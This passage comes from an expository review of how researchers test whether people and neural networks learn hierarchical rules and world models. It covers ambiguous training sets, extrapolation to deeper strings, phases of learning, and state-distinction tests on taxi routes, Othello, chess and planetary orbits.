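| Memory and order | First red | Second red | Third red | Fourth red |
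|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack, nested | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Queue, nested | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Stack, cross-serial | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Queue, cross-serial | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If people produce nested order by searching a queue, they should click faster as they approach the end. If they use a stack, they should click at a steady pace. Psychologists had already seen people speed up when repeating a list of numbers backward, but not forward.

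Ferrigno and colleagues timed correct sequences and left out the pause before the first red shape, since people may spend it preparing for the second half. With six items, each click came about 137 milliseconds faster than the last in the nested group and about 36 milliseconds faster in the cross-serial group. With eight items, the figures were about 186 and 82. People might speed up somewhat in any order, perhaps because fewer shapes remain to choose from, but that would affect both groups. The steeper drop in click times in the nested group suggests repeated searches through a queue. The steeper drop remained among people who got more than 80% of sequences right, so it did not come only from people still learning the rule.

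Ferrigno and colleagues also built a queue model and a stack model and fitted both to each person's clicks and times, including those from incorrect sequences. The queue model fitted the nested group much better, but the stack model fitted the cross-serial group slightly better. The stack model predicts that people producing cross-serial order will pause longer before the first red shape as the list grows, and they did. However, the nested group also paused longer there, which the stack model does not predict, and both groups paused longer before their first blue click, which neither model predicts. People may have needed more time to look over more shapes. The evidence for a queue therefore comes mainly from the nested group.

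According to the queue model, the nested group made errors for two reasons. They used a wrong rule about twice as often as the cross-serial group, mostly early in training. With eight items, they also more often forgot which shapes they had chosen or in what order (12% against 8%). This extra forgetting is consistent with a queue, because each repeated search is another chance to forget.

These findings apply to one way of doing one task. When Silva's team showed people whole strings of letters at once, the participants relied on visual symmetry and failed without it, which suggests that they used neither a stack nor a queue. Studies of sentence comprehension have also found that extra clauses between related words reduce accuracy without slowing retrieval, whereas searching through a queue should take longer with more clauses. But the clicking experiment shows that producing nested sequences,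 even at a new depth, is not evidence of a stack. In formal theory, unlimited nesting requires only a memory at least as powerful as a stack, and many procedures can meet that requirement.

### Producing strings and assigning structure

Timing can show how a person retrieves a sequence, but not whether the person treats one pair as part of another. Linguists distinguish a grammar's weak generative capacity, which is the set of strings it produces, from its strong generative capacity, which also includes the structure it assigns to each string. For example, the string "flying airplanes" has one structure when it means the activity of flying them and another when it means airplanes in flight. Ferrigno and colleagues say that their experiment, like most work on artificial grammars, concerns only weak generative capacity.

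Ojima and Okanoya argue that, for this reason, even matched pairs do not test hierarchy. Training on A1 A2 B2 B1 can teach a learner that A1 goes with B1 and A2 with B2, and that one pair comes between the members of the other. Nothing in the strings indicates that the inner pair is subordinate to the outer one. Psychologists have long used strings of the form AXB, in which A predicts B and X can be anything, without claiming that X is subordinate to A and B.

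The order of nouns and verbs in an English sentence reveals little about its structure. "John, who Mary liked, smiled" and "John, when Mary came, smiled" both place one subject and verb inside another, but the inner clause belongs with "John" in the first sentence and with "smiled" in the second. A sentence can also be hierarchical without this nesting. "Bob believes Mary came" has the order noun, verb, noun, verb, like the supposedly simple string ABAB, yet "Mary came" is part of what Bob believes.

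Linguists establish such groupings by their effects on meaning. Adding "Bill did so too" to the sentence about Mary's arrival implies that Bill also smiled when she came, which shows that the inner clause goes with the verb. Experimenters cannot use this method with meaningless strings of shapes or syllables. Levelt (2019) calls detecting hidden hierarchy in people's responses an underdeveloped issue in this field.

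One way to improve the test is to give the strings meanings. In a 2021 experiment by Poletiek's team, people learned a nested artificial language alongside scenes that illustrated its sentences, and they could then interpret new sentences. An experimenter can use such a language to test whether people have learned the structure, by choosing scenes that fit a sentence under one grouping of its words but not under another.

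## Decide what training leaves open, and test beyond it

Someone who trains a neural network from scratch chooses all of its training data, and so can choose what the data leave undecided. The data might be sentences, routes through a city (random walks or only shortest paths), or rewards that fit both the intended goal and a proxy goal.

One option is to train on an ambiguous set, in which every example fits both a structural rule and a surface rule, and test on items for which the two rules give different answers. Another option is an extrapolation test, which uses strings longer or more deeply nested than any in training.

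### Two rules for forming a question

The best-known ambiguous training set comes from English questions, such as turning "The zebra does chuckle" into "Does the zebra chuckle?" A learner could do this by moving the main verb's auxiliary (a helping verb such as "does") to the front, or by moving whichever auxiliary comes first. Only the main-auxiliary rule requires grouping the words into phrases.

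Moving the main auxiliary of "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle" to the front gives the question "Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?", while moving the first auxiliary gives "Don't your zebras that dance do chuckle?" Chomsky argued that children rarely hear sentences that show which rule is correct, yet all learn the main-auxiliary rule, so they must have an innate bias toward rules based on hierarchy. Some linguists dispute that such sentences are rare.

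McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) tested whether neural networks have this bias in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* The last word of each input indicated whether the network should copy the sentence or turn it into a question. Sentences with a clause attached to the subject, like the zebra sentence, appeared in training only as sentences to copy, so both rules fit every training question. Training therefore included this type of sentence and left open only how to make a question from it.

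McCoy and colleagues scored only the first word of each test question, because most networks made unrelated mistakes later in the question. They dropped test sentences whose two auxiliaries were identical, since both rules then produce the same first word. They also dropped sentences with one singular and one plural auxiliary, because a network might have solved those by choosing the auxiliary that agreed in number with the subject.

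A second ambiguous task tested whether any preference for hierarchy extended beyond the first task. The networks had to put past-tense sentences into the present tense, where they could make the verb agree with its subject or with the nearest noun. In "My zebra by the yaks swam", the verb becomes "swims" if it agrees with "zebra" and "swim" if it agrees with "yaks".

The table shows how often the networks followed the hierarchical rule, in percent. Each figure is the median across 100 networks that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training examples. The first four rows show recurrent networks, which read one word at a time. GRUs and LSTMs add controls on what a recurrent network retains, and attention lets a network use earlier words as it produces its output.

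| Network | Questions | Tenses |
|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network, attention by content | 64 | 0 |
| GRU, attention by position | 78 | 0 |
| LSTM, attention by position | 5 | 0 |
| GRU, with brackets marking the phrases | 35 | 0 |
| Tree-shaped network, incorrect trees | 5 | 7 |
| Tree-shaped network, correct trees | 99 | 94 |

On the question task, two of the ordinary network designs usually moved the main auxiliary, as the hierarchical rule requires. Neither ever followed the hierarchical rule on the tense task, so something specific to the question task must have produced the first result. Tested on questions alone, both designs would have seemed biased toward hierarchy. Only the networks built around each sentence's correct grammatical tree followed the hierarchical rule on both tasks.

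Some surface rules also give the right answer for the zebra sentence. One is "move the first auxiliary that doesn't directly follow *who* or *that*", which fits all the training questions too. This rule would fail on an item such as "The newts that my yak does see don't fly", where it would wrongly move "does". Designers who use an ambiguous training set therefore still need to search for rival rules they haven't listed, as they would with any other test.

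Results also varied widely between networks of the same design. The simple recurrent networks in the first row ranged from 17% to 90% on questions, so the result from one trained network is weak evidence about its design.

### Preference and ability

The training data perfectly fit the rule of moving the first auxiliary, so a network that follows this rule has made no error about them. The test measures which of the two rules the network's answers follow when the training data allow both. It doesn't measure which rules the network can learn.

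McCoy and colleagues also trained new networks on unambiguous data. Some training sets included questions that fit only the main-auxiliary rule, and others included questions that fit only the first-auxiliary rule. Ordinary GRUs and tree-shaped networks both learned whichever rule the data supported, and got 100% of first words correct.

Later work found several ways to change the preference. DuSell and Cotterell (2025), in *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, list pretraining on large amounts of text, training on representations of meaning, and continuing to train long after performance on familiar kinds of sentence levels off. They add another method, giving the network a stack. At each step, the network mixes the results of adding an item, removing one, and leaving the stack unchanged, in proportions that ordinary training can adjust.

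Some of these networks preferred the hierarchical main-auxiliary rule after training only on sentences, without grammatical trees. In one case, the whole output was correct 32% of the time on average, whereas earlier networks had typically scored 0%. A stack seems to make the hierarchical rule easier for a network to learn, although most of the questions it produced were still wrong.

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) uses the probability the network assigns to the main auxiliary, which is a finer measure than the first word. This probability separates a network that gives the right word only slightly more probability than the alternatives from one that gives it nearly all the probability.

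### How much evidence changes the preference

An experimenter can measure the strength of a preference by adding disambiguating examples, which fit only one of the rules. For example, separate copies of a network could be trained with 0%, 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% of these examples. A network that switches to the hierarchical rule at 0.01% had a weaker preference for the surface rule than one that switches at 1%. If no copy switches, the network may be unable to learn the hierarchical rule from this kind of data, which an experimenter could not find out from a single ambiguous training set.

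The evidence can also come from earlier training on another language. In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) trained networks on one language and then on English. They removed from the English text any sentence with another noun between subject and verb, like "Dogs on the donkey play", along with deeply nested sentences. Half the networks had seen many such sentences in the first language and half had not. The researchers tested whether this earlier evidence would help the networks make English verbs agree with their subjects.

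The evidence in the first language helped slightly. On pairs of English sentences where guessing gives 50%, it raised accuracy from 56.0% to 61.5% when the first language was also English. The gain was 1.7 percentage points for German, 1.0 for Russian and 0.5 for Japanese. On a smaller set of natural sentences, the German evidence lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. When Yamaguchi and colleagues used English in both stages but gave its words different codes in each, the benefit disappeared. The networks' knowledge of agreement apparently remained tied to particular words.

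Disambiguating examples can also enter the training set unnoticed. McCoy and colleagues trained GRUs on both of their tasks together, with unambiguous questions and ambiguous tenses. When the sentences in both tasks contained auxiliaries, the networks followed the hierarchical rule for 99% of the tenses. McCoy and colleagues concluded that this apparent transfer of a general principle between tasks was probably spurious, because the question data included sentences to copy, such as "my zebras by the yak do read", that directly show a verb agreeing with the more distant noun. An experimenter therefore has to search the whole training set for such examples, including the parts meant for other tasks.

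### Longer and deeper strings

Training strings that stop at n = 16 fit the rule AⁿBⁿ, but they also fit a rule that matches AⁿBⁿ only up to n = 40. An extrapolation test with n above 40 is the only behavioral way to tell the two rules apart.

Length and depth need separate scores. The strings `()()()()` and `(((())))` both contain eight brackets, but the first is one level deep and the second is four. If the training set includes long, shallow strings, a failure on deep ones can't be due simply to unfamiliar length. A single average would hide such a failure, especially if most test strings were short.

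A dispute over a network trained to imitate a Bayesian learner shows how much the choice of score matters. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, a probability for each possible grammar, and updates these probabilities as it sees strings. Yang and Piantadosi had built one that favored grammars with short descriptions and could learn many artificial languages from ten or fewer examples, but it took up to seven days to learn one language and could not handle a large body of English.

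In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) tried to give an LSTM similar biases. They generated 25,000 artificial languages from a prior that favored simple descriptions. For each language, they trained a copy of the network on 10 to 200 strings, tested the copy on other strings, and adjusted the original network's starting weights so that the next copy would learn better.

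They then tested the network on 56 languages it had not met. It learned from about as few examples as the Bayesian learner, while a standard network needed about ten times as many. The score, which they took over from Yang and Piantadosi, combines two proportions:

- precision = the share of the network's 25 most probable strings that belong to the language
- recall = the share of the language's 25 most probable strings that the network produces
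- F-score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Well, Tarshish and colleagues (August 2026) objected in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"* that this F-score hides failures on longer strings. In the AⁿBⁿ data, a string stops growing with probability 1/3 at each step, so the probability of a given n is (1/3)(2/3)ⁿ⁻¹. The 25 most probable strings are therefore those with n from 1 to 25. Only about one string in 25,000 is longer, and the F-score ignores them.

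Well and colleagues instead tested every n up to 1,000. They counted the network as correct if it gave the highest probability to the end of the string at the right point and nowhere else. This test is lenient because the network can pass even if its other predictions are inaccurate.

| Training strings | Largest n in training | F-score | Largest n with correct ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 0.68 | 51 |
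| 100 | 9 | 0.84 | 39 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 1 | 38 |
| 10,000 | 25 | 1 | 42 |
| 100,000 | 37 | 1 | 45 |

As the training set grew from 10 to 1,000 strings, the F-score rose to its maximum, but the network could count over a smaller range. With 1,000 strings, it still counted to more than twice the largest n it had seen, which it couldn't have done by only memorizing strings. But beyond n = 38 it ended strings too early, and the error grew with n. An LSTM can in principle count exactly, so its design doesn't explain the failure. The grammar that Yang and Piantadosi's learner found works for every n.

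Overlap between training and test strings can also inflate scores. In one of the 56 languages, the number of As must be a power of two, and almost 96% of a million test strings were A or AA, both of which occurred in training. Another language has a much simpler rule, allowing any string that begins with A and ends with B, but only 6 of its 13,717 distinct test strings appeared in the ten training examples. A network that memorizes will therefore seem better at the more complex language.

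Well and colleagues also dispute that the network acquired a Bayesian prior. The preparation changed only the network's starting weights, and McCoy and Griffiths then trained it on each language for 6 to 15 passes through the data. When Well and colleagues trained it for 55 passes, its predictions for new strings got worse in languages where the test strings overlapped little with training. Stopping early might work like a prior by keeping the network close to its starting weights, but Well and colleagues reply that the known proof of this covers only much simpler models.

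The comment does not affect the original finding about common strings, but it undermines the stronger conclusion that the network generalizes as the Bayesian learner does. Well and colleagues tested longer strings in only two languages, however, and with only one of the 40 networks that McCoy and Griffiths had released. McCoy and Griffiths gave feedback on a draft of the comment but do not appear to have published a reply.

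A separate comment, *Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?*, disputes their claims about English. On English, the prepared network predicted the next word only slightly better than a standard one after training on all 8.5 million words of speech to children. But on most of McCoy and Griffiths' 12 English tests with repeated structures, such as "the book on the chair in the room", the prepared network did better than the standard one as they added levels.

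### Frequency, position and the right answer

How long a network has trained matters as well as what it trained on, because it may use different cues at different stages. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tracks language models as they learn to answer questions such as "Which is larger, France or Brazil?" France appears about three times as often as Brazil in the training text. A model that picks the more frequent name or the first name in the question will answer France, and only one that uses the countries' areas will answer Brazil.

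Chan and colleagues trained small models (163 million parameters) on ordinary text and saved a checkpoint every 200 steps. For each checkpoint, they fitted a regression that predicted the model's choices from frequency, position and area. They removed one cue at a time to see how much worse the predictions became. They asked about every pair of countries in both orders, so that a preference for one position could not be mistaken for a preference for particular countries.

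The models did not learn the task from ordinary text alone, so Chan and colleagues mixed in different numbers of sentences that correctly stated which of two countries was larger.

| Share of task data | Main cue as training progressed |
|---|---|
| 0% or 0.01% | frequency, then position until the end |
| 0.1% | frequency, then position, then area |
| 1% | frequency, then area |

The frequency phase was nearly the same in all four conditions, peaking around step 200. Area began to matter at about step 2,500 with 0.1% task data, and within the first 1,000 steps with 1%. An experimenter might have concluded from the 0.01% mixture alone that such a model can't learn the comparison, and would have missed the position phase by trying only 1%. When Chan and colleagues selected text that mentioned all countries about equally often, the frequency phase became much weaker, which is good evidence that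 unequal mentions cause it.

They call the last phase the correct algorithm. In a check with 1% task data, they left a fifth of the country pairs out of the task sentences. Area came to predict the model's choices on those pairs about as well as on the others, so the model had not just memorized pairs. But it could have learned a rough ranking of countries by size without storing their areas, and the regression could not distinguish the two.

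The same order of phases appeared in OLMo 2, a family of larger models whose developers released the training data and many intermediate versions. On the country question, the models with 1 and 7 billion parameters never moved beyond using position, while those with 13 and 32 billion went on to use area. Larger countries tend to be mentioned more often, so frequency often gives the right answer when the question is which country is larger. Asking which is smaller separates frequency from area. In the earliest version of the largest model, frequency was the main cue in eight of nine such reversed tasks, even though it usually gives the wrong answer in them.

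Accuracy alone would misrepresent this development. The 13-billion-parameter model answered 67% of the comparisons correctly in its first released version, about 54% soon afterward, and 74% at the end. The early score was probably due largely to frequency, so the drop doesn't mean the model had lost an ability to compare sizes.

Testing at several points in training also guards against stopping too soon, since some networks adopt the hierarchical question rule only long after their ordinary scores level off. But a network may never reach a point where it has learned the structure without memorizing any strings. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, count a string as memorized once the model predicts it better than it ever would if trained on everything except that string. They trained language models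 on artificial grammars and found that the models had memorized some strings by the time they predicted new strings best. Even early in training, therefore, generalization has to be measured on strings that were never in the training data.

### Models that began with the broadest pattern

Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (June 2026) seem to report the opposite order of learning in *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*. They conclude that networks start from the most abstract patterns and learn local ones later.

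Their artificial language had four categories of 40 words each, M, N, P and Q, and every string contained one word from each category in that order. An extra word at the start or end kept the categories from always occupying the same positions. N, P and Q were each divided into two halves, and words from one half of N went only with words from the matching halves of P and Q. The halves of P and Q were divided again into matching groups of ten.

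One model learned the four broad categories by step 24,000, the halves by step 69,000 and the groups of ten by step 134,000. A hundred other models learned the levels in the same order. At step 15,000, one of those hundred ranked all 40 Q words above every other word when the preceding word was a P word, but it mixed up the groups, rating some combinations that never occurred in training above others that did.

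The two studies conflict less than their descriptions suggest, because in both the models first learned something simple that improved many predictions and learned finer distinctions later. In Wang and colleagues' language, the broad pattern is that a Q word follows a P word. This pattern is abstract in that it covers many words, but it is also a simple fact about neighboring words. A model that has learned only this misses distinctions needed for the right answer, much as a model that always picks the more frequent country doesn't use area.

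The sizes of the categories may explain the order. Knowing that a Q word comes next narrows about 170 possible words to 40, while each later distinction only halves the number that remain. The halves also help predict both P and Q words, whereas the groups of ten help only with Q words.

The models also differed greatly in size. Wang and colleagues' models had one layer and represented each word with four numbers, while the small models in the country study had 12 layers and used 768 numbers per word. Four numbers leave little room to keep 170 words apart, which could itself favor broad categories at first.

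Word frequency is another difference an experimenter could test directly. Wang and colleagues generated every permitted combination once, so the words in a category were all about equally common. If a few Q words were far more common than the rest, a model might begin by predicting those words everywhere and learn the categories only afterward. The country models similarly began with the most frequent names.

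## Test for a world model from the outside

A network that has learned to continue sequences of moves or directions may have a world model of the domain, or may have learned only which moves tend to follow which. The usual way to test this from the network's outputs alone is to measure how often its next move is legal. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, showed that a predictor with no information about the state can score almost perfectly on this test.

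They assume the domain is a finite automaton, so the current state determines what may come next. They define a network as having recovered the automaton if it allows exactly the legal continuations after every legal sequence. A network that was right about every next move would satisfy this definition, because any continuation is a series of single moves. But a network that is right about nearly every next move can be far from satisfying it.

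### The stacking game

Their example is a variant of Connect Four. Two players take turns dropping disks into seven columns until the board is full, and four in a row does not end the game. The only illegal move is to drop a disk into a full column, so the state is just the number of disks in each column.

Suppose a predictor always gives each of the seven columns a probability of 1/7. If the columns are 1,000 disks high, each can hold from 0 to 1,000 disks, so there are 1,001⁷ possible states. No column is full in 1,000⁷ of them. Every guess is therefore legal in (1,000/1,001)⁷ of the states, or about 99.3%, even though the predictor ignores the board.

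Longer continuations can distinguish states that allow the same next moves. For example, suppose each column holds up to 1,000 disks and two boards differ only in column 1, which has 997 disks on one board and 998 on the other. If the other columns have plenty of room, every continuation of one or two moves is legal on both boards. Three more disks in column 1 fit only on the first board, so 1, 1, 1 is the shortest continuation that distinguishes the two states.

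The Myhill-Nerode theorem, a 1950s result about finite automata, guarantees that such a continuation exists for any two states of an automaton with no redundant states. If every continuation were legal from both states or from neither, one of them would be redundant. In the small letter grammar described earlier, one symbol is always enough to tell two states apart, because the four states all allow different sets of next symbols. In the stacking game it can take 1,000 moves, and a test that looks only one move ahead will miss the difference.

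### Compression and distinction

Vafa and colleagues turn the theorem into a test. The boundary from one state to another is the set of continuations that are legal from the first state but become illegal from the second only at their last move. In the example, 1, 1, 1 and 2, 1, 1, 1 belong to the boundary, but 1, 1, 1, 2 does not, because it is already illegal from the second state at its third move.

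A network has boundaries of its own. It accepts a continuation if it gives every move in it more than some threshold probability, usually 1%. Its boundary between two sequences consists of the continuations that it accepts after one sequence but not after the other, again cut off at the move where they part. Three scores compare this boundary with the true one:

- distinction recall = the share of the true boundary that the network also accepts after one sequence and rejects after the other
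- distinction precision = the share of the network's boundary that really is legal from one state and illegal from the other
- compression precision = the share of tests in which the network treats two sequences that lead to the same state alike

In the small letter grammar, for example, VX and MV both lead to state 4, so a network that allows R after VX should also allow it after MV. There is no true boundary between these two prefixes, so any difference in what the network allows after them counts as an error.

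The predictor that guesses uniformly accepts every continuation after every sequence. It never separates two boards, so its distinction recall is 0. Its compression precision is 1, because it treats all sequences alike, including those that lead to the same board. A network that stored every move but never computed the column heights could fail in the opposite way, by separating sequences that lead to the same board. An experimenter therefore needs to measure both compression and distinction.

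### Taxi routes in Manhattan

In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a separate network on each of three sets of routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. Each training sequence gave an origin, a destination and the compass direction of every move between them. The first set contained the shortest paths between the start and end points of real taxi rides. The second contained shortest paths after random traffic delays had changed the effective length of each street. The third contained random walks.

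They also tested the networks with detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's chosen turn with a random legal alternative, and the network had to continue to the destination from there. In the table, 1.00 is a perfect score. The probe is a small model that predicts the current intersection from the network's internal activity.

| Measure | Shortest paths | Shortest paths with traffic | Random walks |
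|---|---|---|---|
| Next move is legal | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Probe finds the intersection | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Compression precision | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes, no detours | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Valid routes, 1% detours | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Valid routes, 10% detours | 0.08 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
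| Valid routes, 50% detours | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Valid routes, 75% detours | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |

The network trained on shortest paths found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of places. But when detours replaced one turn in a hundred, about three in ten of its routes became invalid. Routes in this set average about 38 turns, so roughly a third of them would have included at least one detour. In most cases, a single detour was apparently enough to make the network produce an impossible route.

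The random-walk network did far better on every measure that separated the networks. It was also larger than the shortest-path network, with 1.5 billion parameters against 89 million, and trained on more data, with 91 million sequences against 2.9 million. But the traffic network also had 1.5 billion parameters and trained on 31 million sequences, and it scored about as badly as the shortest-path network. The variety of the routes therefore probably mattered more than the size of the network.

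Training on shortest paths does not show whether a turn that never occurs is impossible or just inefficient. A network may give a legal but pointless turn a probability below 1% because good routes avoid it. This would lower the compression and distinction scores even if the network represented the street correctly. The detour test avoids this problem because it checks whether the turns that the network generates after a detour exist, and the shortest-path network generated some that did not.

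### Othello and seating puzzles

Vafa and colleagues ran the same tests on two networks that Kenneth Li's team had trained on Othello, one on championship games and the other on synthetic games. Other researchers have read the state of the board from these networks' internal activity. Both networks did well at choosing legal moves, but the championship network scored 0.00 on compression precision and 0.27 on distinction recall, while the synthetic network scored 0.98 and 1.00.

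The detour results were again consistent with these scores. With one move in ten replaced at random, the championship network finished only 5% of its games legally, while the synthetic network finished 97%. A network trained only to predict moves can therefore come very close to recovering the rules of a game. The championship network probably learned them less well because strong players play only a small part of what the rules allow.

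Vafa and colleagues used the seating puzzles to test large language models that they had not trained. Three people sit in three seats, and the state is the set of arrangements that the statements so far allow. For example, "A is in seat 1 and B is in seat 2" leaves the same single arrangement as "A is in seat 1 and C is in seat 3". A model that tracks the state should accept the same further statements in both cases.

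GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose statements fixed the whole arrangement, but its compression precision was 0.21 and its distinction recall 0.56. The largest version of Qwen 1.5 had the highest compression precision of the eight models, at 0.53, and the highest distinction recall of any model was 0.57. The models reasoned in writing before each answer, and one inconsistent pair of answers was enough to fail a compression test. The low scores may therefore come partly from unreliable deduction rather than a missing representation of the seats. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, and no rerun on later models seems to have appeared, so the results are a poor guide to what 2026 models can do.

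### The acceptance threshold

The scores depend on the probability threshold below which a move counts as rejected. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, object that this threshold is ad hoc. Vafa and colleagues had tried several values on the taxi networks, using smaller samples than in the main experiment.

| Threshold | Random walks, compression | Random walks, recall | Shortest paths, compression | Shortest paths, recall |
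|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 1% | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 0.01% | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| 0.0001% | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.70 | 0.29 |

Lowering the threshold makes a network accept more continuations, so it treats more sequences alike. Compression rises, and at some point the network stops distinguishing states that differ. Vafa and colleagues conclude that none of the networks has a coherent world model at any threshold. That is correct by their definition, but a threshold of 1% makes the random-walk network look worse than one of 0.01%, where it scores 0.79 and 0.97. The absolute scores depend on the threshold, but the contrast between the two training sets does not, because the shortest-path network's recall never exceeds 0.29.

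### Searching for an illegal move in chess

Vafa and colleagues also acknowledge that their framework covers only finite automata, so it does not apply to brackets nested without limit, for instance. Balogh and Jelasity use a definition that needs only a way of listing the legal moves after any sequence. They call a network sound if it outputs a legal move after every legal sequence. One counterexample therefore shows that a network is not sound, and no threshold is needed.

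Balogh and Jelasity looked for counterexamples in chess with an adversary that plays white and always moves legally. The adversary chooses the move after which the network gives the highest probability to any single illegal reply. They tested 24 networks, one for each combination of six game collections and four training methods. On games like those in training, the networks trained on the largest collections chose legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time. None of the 24 was sound, and for most of them at least one adversary forced an illegal move in nearly every game.

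The choice of adversary mattered a great deal. Vafa and colleagues had made one version of their detours harder by substituting the legal move to which the network gave the lowest probability. In chess, this adversary was about as effective as one that moved at random. A network can therefore pass a test that uses unlikely moves but fail against an adversary that searches for its weak points. Many networks also became unreliable in games longer than 150 moves, the maximum in training, so they had apparently not learned rules that apply at any length.

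These results complicate the finding that random data are better. The adversary beat an ordinary network trained on 10 million random games 97% of the time, but it beat one trained on 16 million human games only about 38% of the time. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that the second network was steering games back to familiar positions, where it had learned which moves are good. When they began games with 60 random legal moves, the adversary's success rate against this network rose to 86%. That supports their suspicion, but the rate was still lower than the 97% against the network trained on random games, even though that network had played from openings familiar to it.

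Soundness is also a weaker property than recovery. A network that predicted only one legal move in each position would be sound, even if other moves were legal. The adversary can reveal gaps in what a network has learned about the rules, but if the adversary fails, that does not show that the network has learned them all.

### Whether an approximate map is a map

Both definitions allow no errors, yet people find their way with maps that contain mistakes. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use the term "world model" for many things, and that such a model need not capture every aspect of its environment. A network could be useful and represent much of the true structure without satisfying either definition.

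The compression test is particularly strict. Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 continuations after one sequence, and a pair failed if any move in any of them fell below the threshold after the other sequence. If the continuations averaged 50 moves and each move had an independent 0.1% chance of failing, only about 22% of pairs would pass, although the network would be right about 99.9% of moves. The random-walk network scored 1.00 on compression when the test looked only one move ahead, and 0.50 with full-length continuations. Small errors that accumulate could produce this pattern, but so could a map that is badly wrong in places.

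To find out which, Vafa and colleagues drew the street map implied by 6,400 routes from the random-walk network. Their program added an invented street only when a route couldn't be drawn with real ones. About 80% of the routes were valid. The others required streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. For comparison, they generated routes from the true map, introduced errors into the same proportion of them, and drew the map those routes implied. That map was much closer to the real one, so they concluded that the network was not just making occasional mistakes with a correct map.

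The comparison may exaggerate the difference. Vafa and colleagues seem to have changed one direction in each corrupted route, but a network that loses track of its position can make several wrong turns in a row. Either route would count as one error.

Detours are a more practical test, because a map should help its user recover from a wrong turn. The random-walk network still completed 97% of its routes when half its turns were replaced, so it had a usable map for most purposes, even though its compression precision was only 0.50. The shortest-path network rarely recovered from even one detour, so it had learned something closer to a collection of good routes than to an approximate map.

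### Testing with a new task

All these tests use the task the network was trained on. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) instead gives networks a little data from a new task and examines how they generalize. If a network has learned the states of a domain, it should give the same answer for two sequences that lead to the same state, on any new task that depends only on the state.

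One of their domains is a line of five positions. Each sequence consists of left steps, right steps and pauses, and the state is the current position. The experimenters assigned each position a random label, 0 or 1, trained the network further on 100 labelled sequences, and checked its labels for other sequences. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels. A score for respecting states measured how consistently the network gave the same label to sequences that ended in the same position. A score for distinguishing states measured how well it distinguished different positions. A score of 0 is uninformative and a score of 1 is perfect on both measures.

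A transformer scored 0.48 for respecting states and 0.68 for distinguishing them, although all its next steps had been legal. An LSTM did better, with 0.78 and 0.92. On Othello, a transformer trained on games scored no better than one that started from random weights.

The networks seemed to group states by their legal next moves. The same steps are legal in the middle three positions of the line, and the networks separated these positions less well than positions with different legal steps. When the experimenters trained a network to reproduce the Othello board, many of the boards it produced were wrong but allowed the right next moves. The stacking game exposes the same gap, because two states with the same legal next moves may differ only several moves later.

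However, random labels are a demanding test. A transformer trained on Othello games was right 95.6% of the time when the new task was to say which colour had more pieces on the board, compared with 75.4% for one not trained on games. The transformer trained on games must have learned something about the board that helped, even if it did not treat the board as a single state.

### From orbits to forces

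The best-known of these experiments concerns planets. In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them with a force that also accounts for many other motions. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict where each planet would be next. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

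They then trained the network further to predict the force on a planet. According to Newton, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. For our solar system, they gave the network the true force at 1% of the points, and it predicted the rest poorly. In a larger experiment with thousands of systems, a program searched for the formula that best matched the network's predicted forces.

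The search found a different formula for each of five samples of systems, and none was Newton's. One was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. As a check, the experimenters ran the same search on the predictions of a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities. It found Newton's formula all five times, so the search could detect the law when the predictions followed it.

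The five formulas are not enough to establish Vafa and colleagues' conclusion that the network behaves as if it used a different law for each sample. A search for formulas will fit accidental patterns in poor predictions, and those patterns could differ between samples even if the network always used the same faulty method. The poor predictions are stronger evidence that the network had not learned anything like Newton's law in a form it could readily use.

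In an additional experiment, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro received a planet's positions at 450 times and the force at ten of them, and had to predict the remaining forces. Most of their answers were poor. The prompt described the forces only as "outcomes", so the models had to recognize them as forces before they could apply the law, which they had certainly read about. The test covered only five solar systems, and all three models are old by the standards of late 2026.

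### Ellipses or forces

A network can predict these orbits without computing forces. The simulation left out the planets' pull on each other, so every planet followed an ellipse, and a network could fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue along it. This is Kepler's method, and it suited the training data as well as Newton's, which uses forces. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found in *From Kepler to Newton* that the design of the network and its inputs determined which method it learned.

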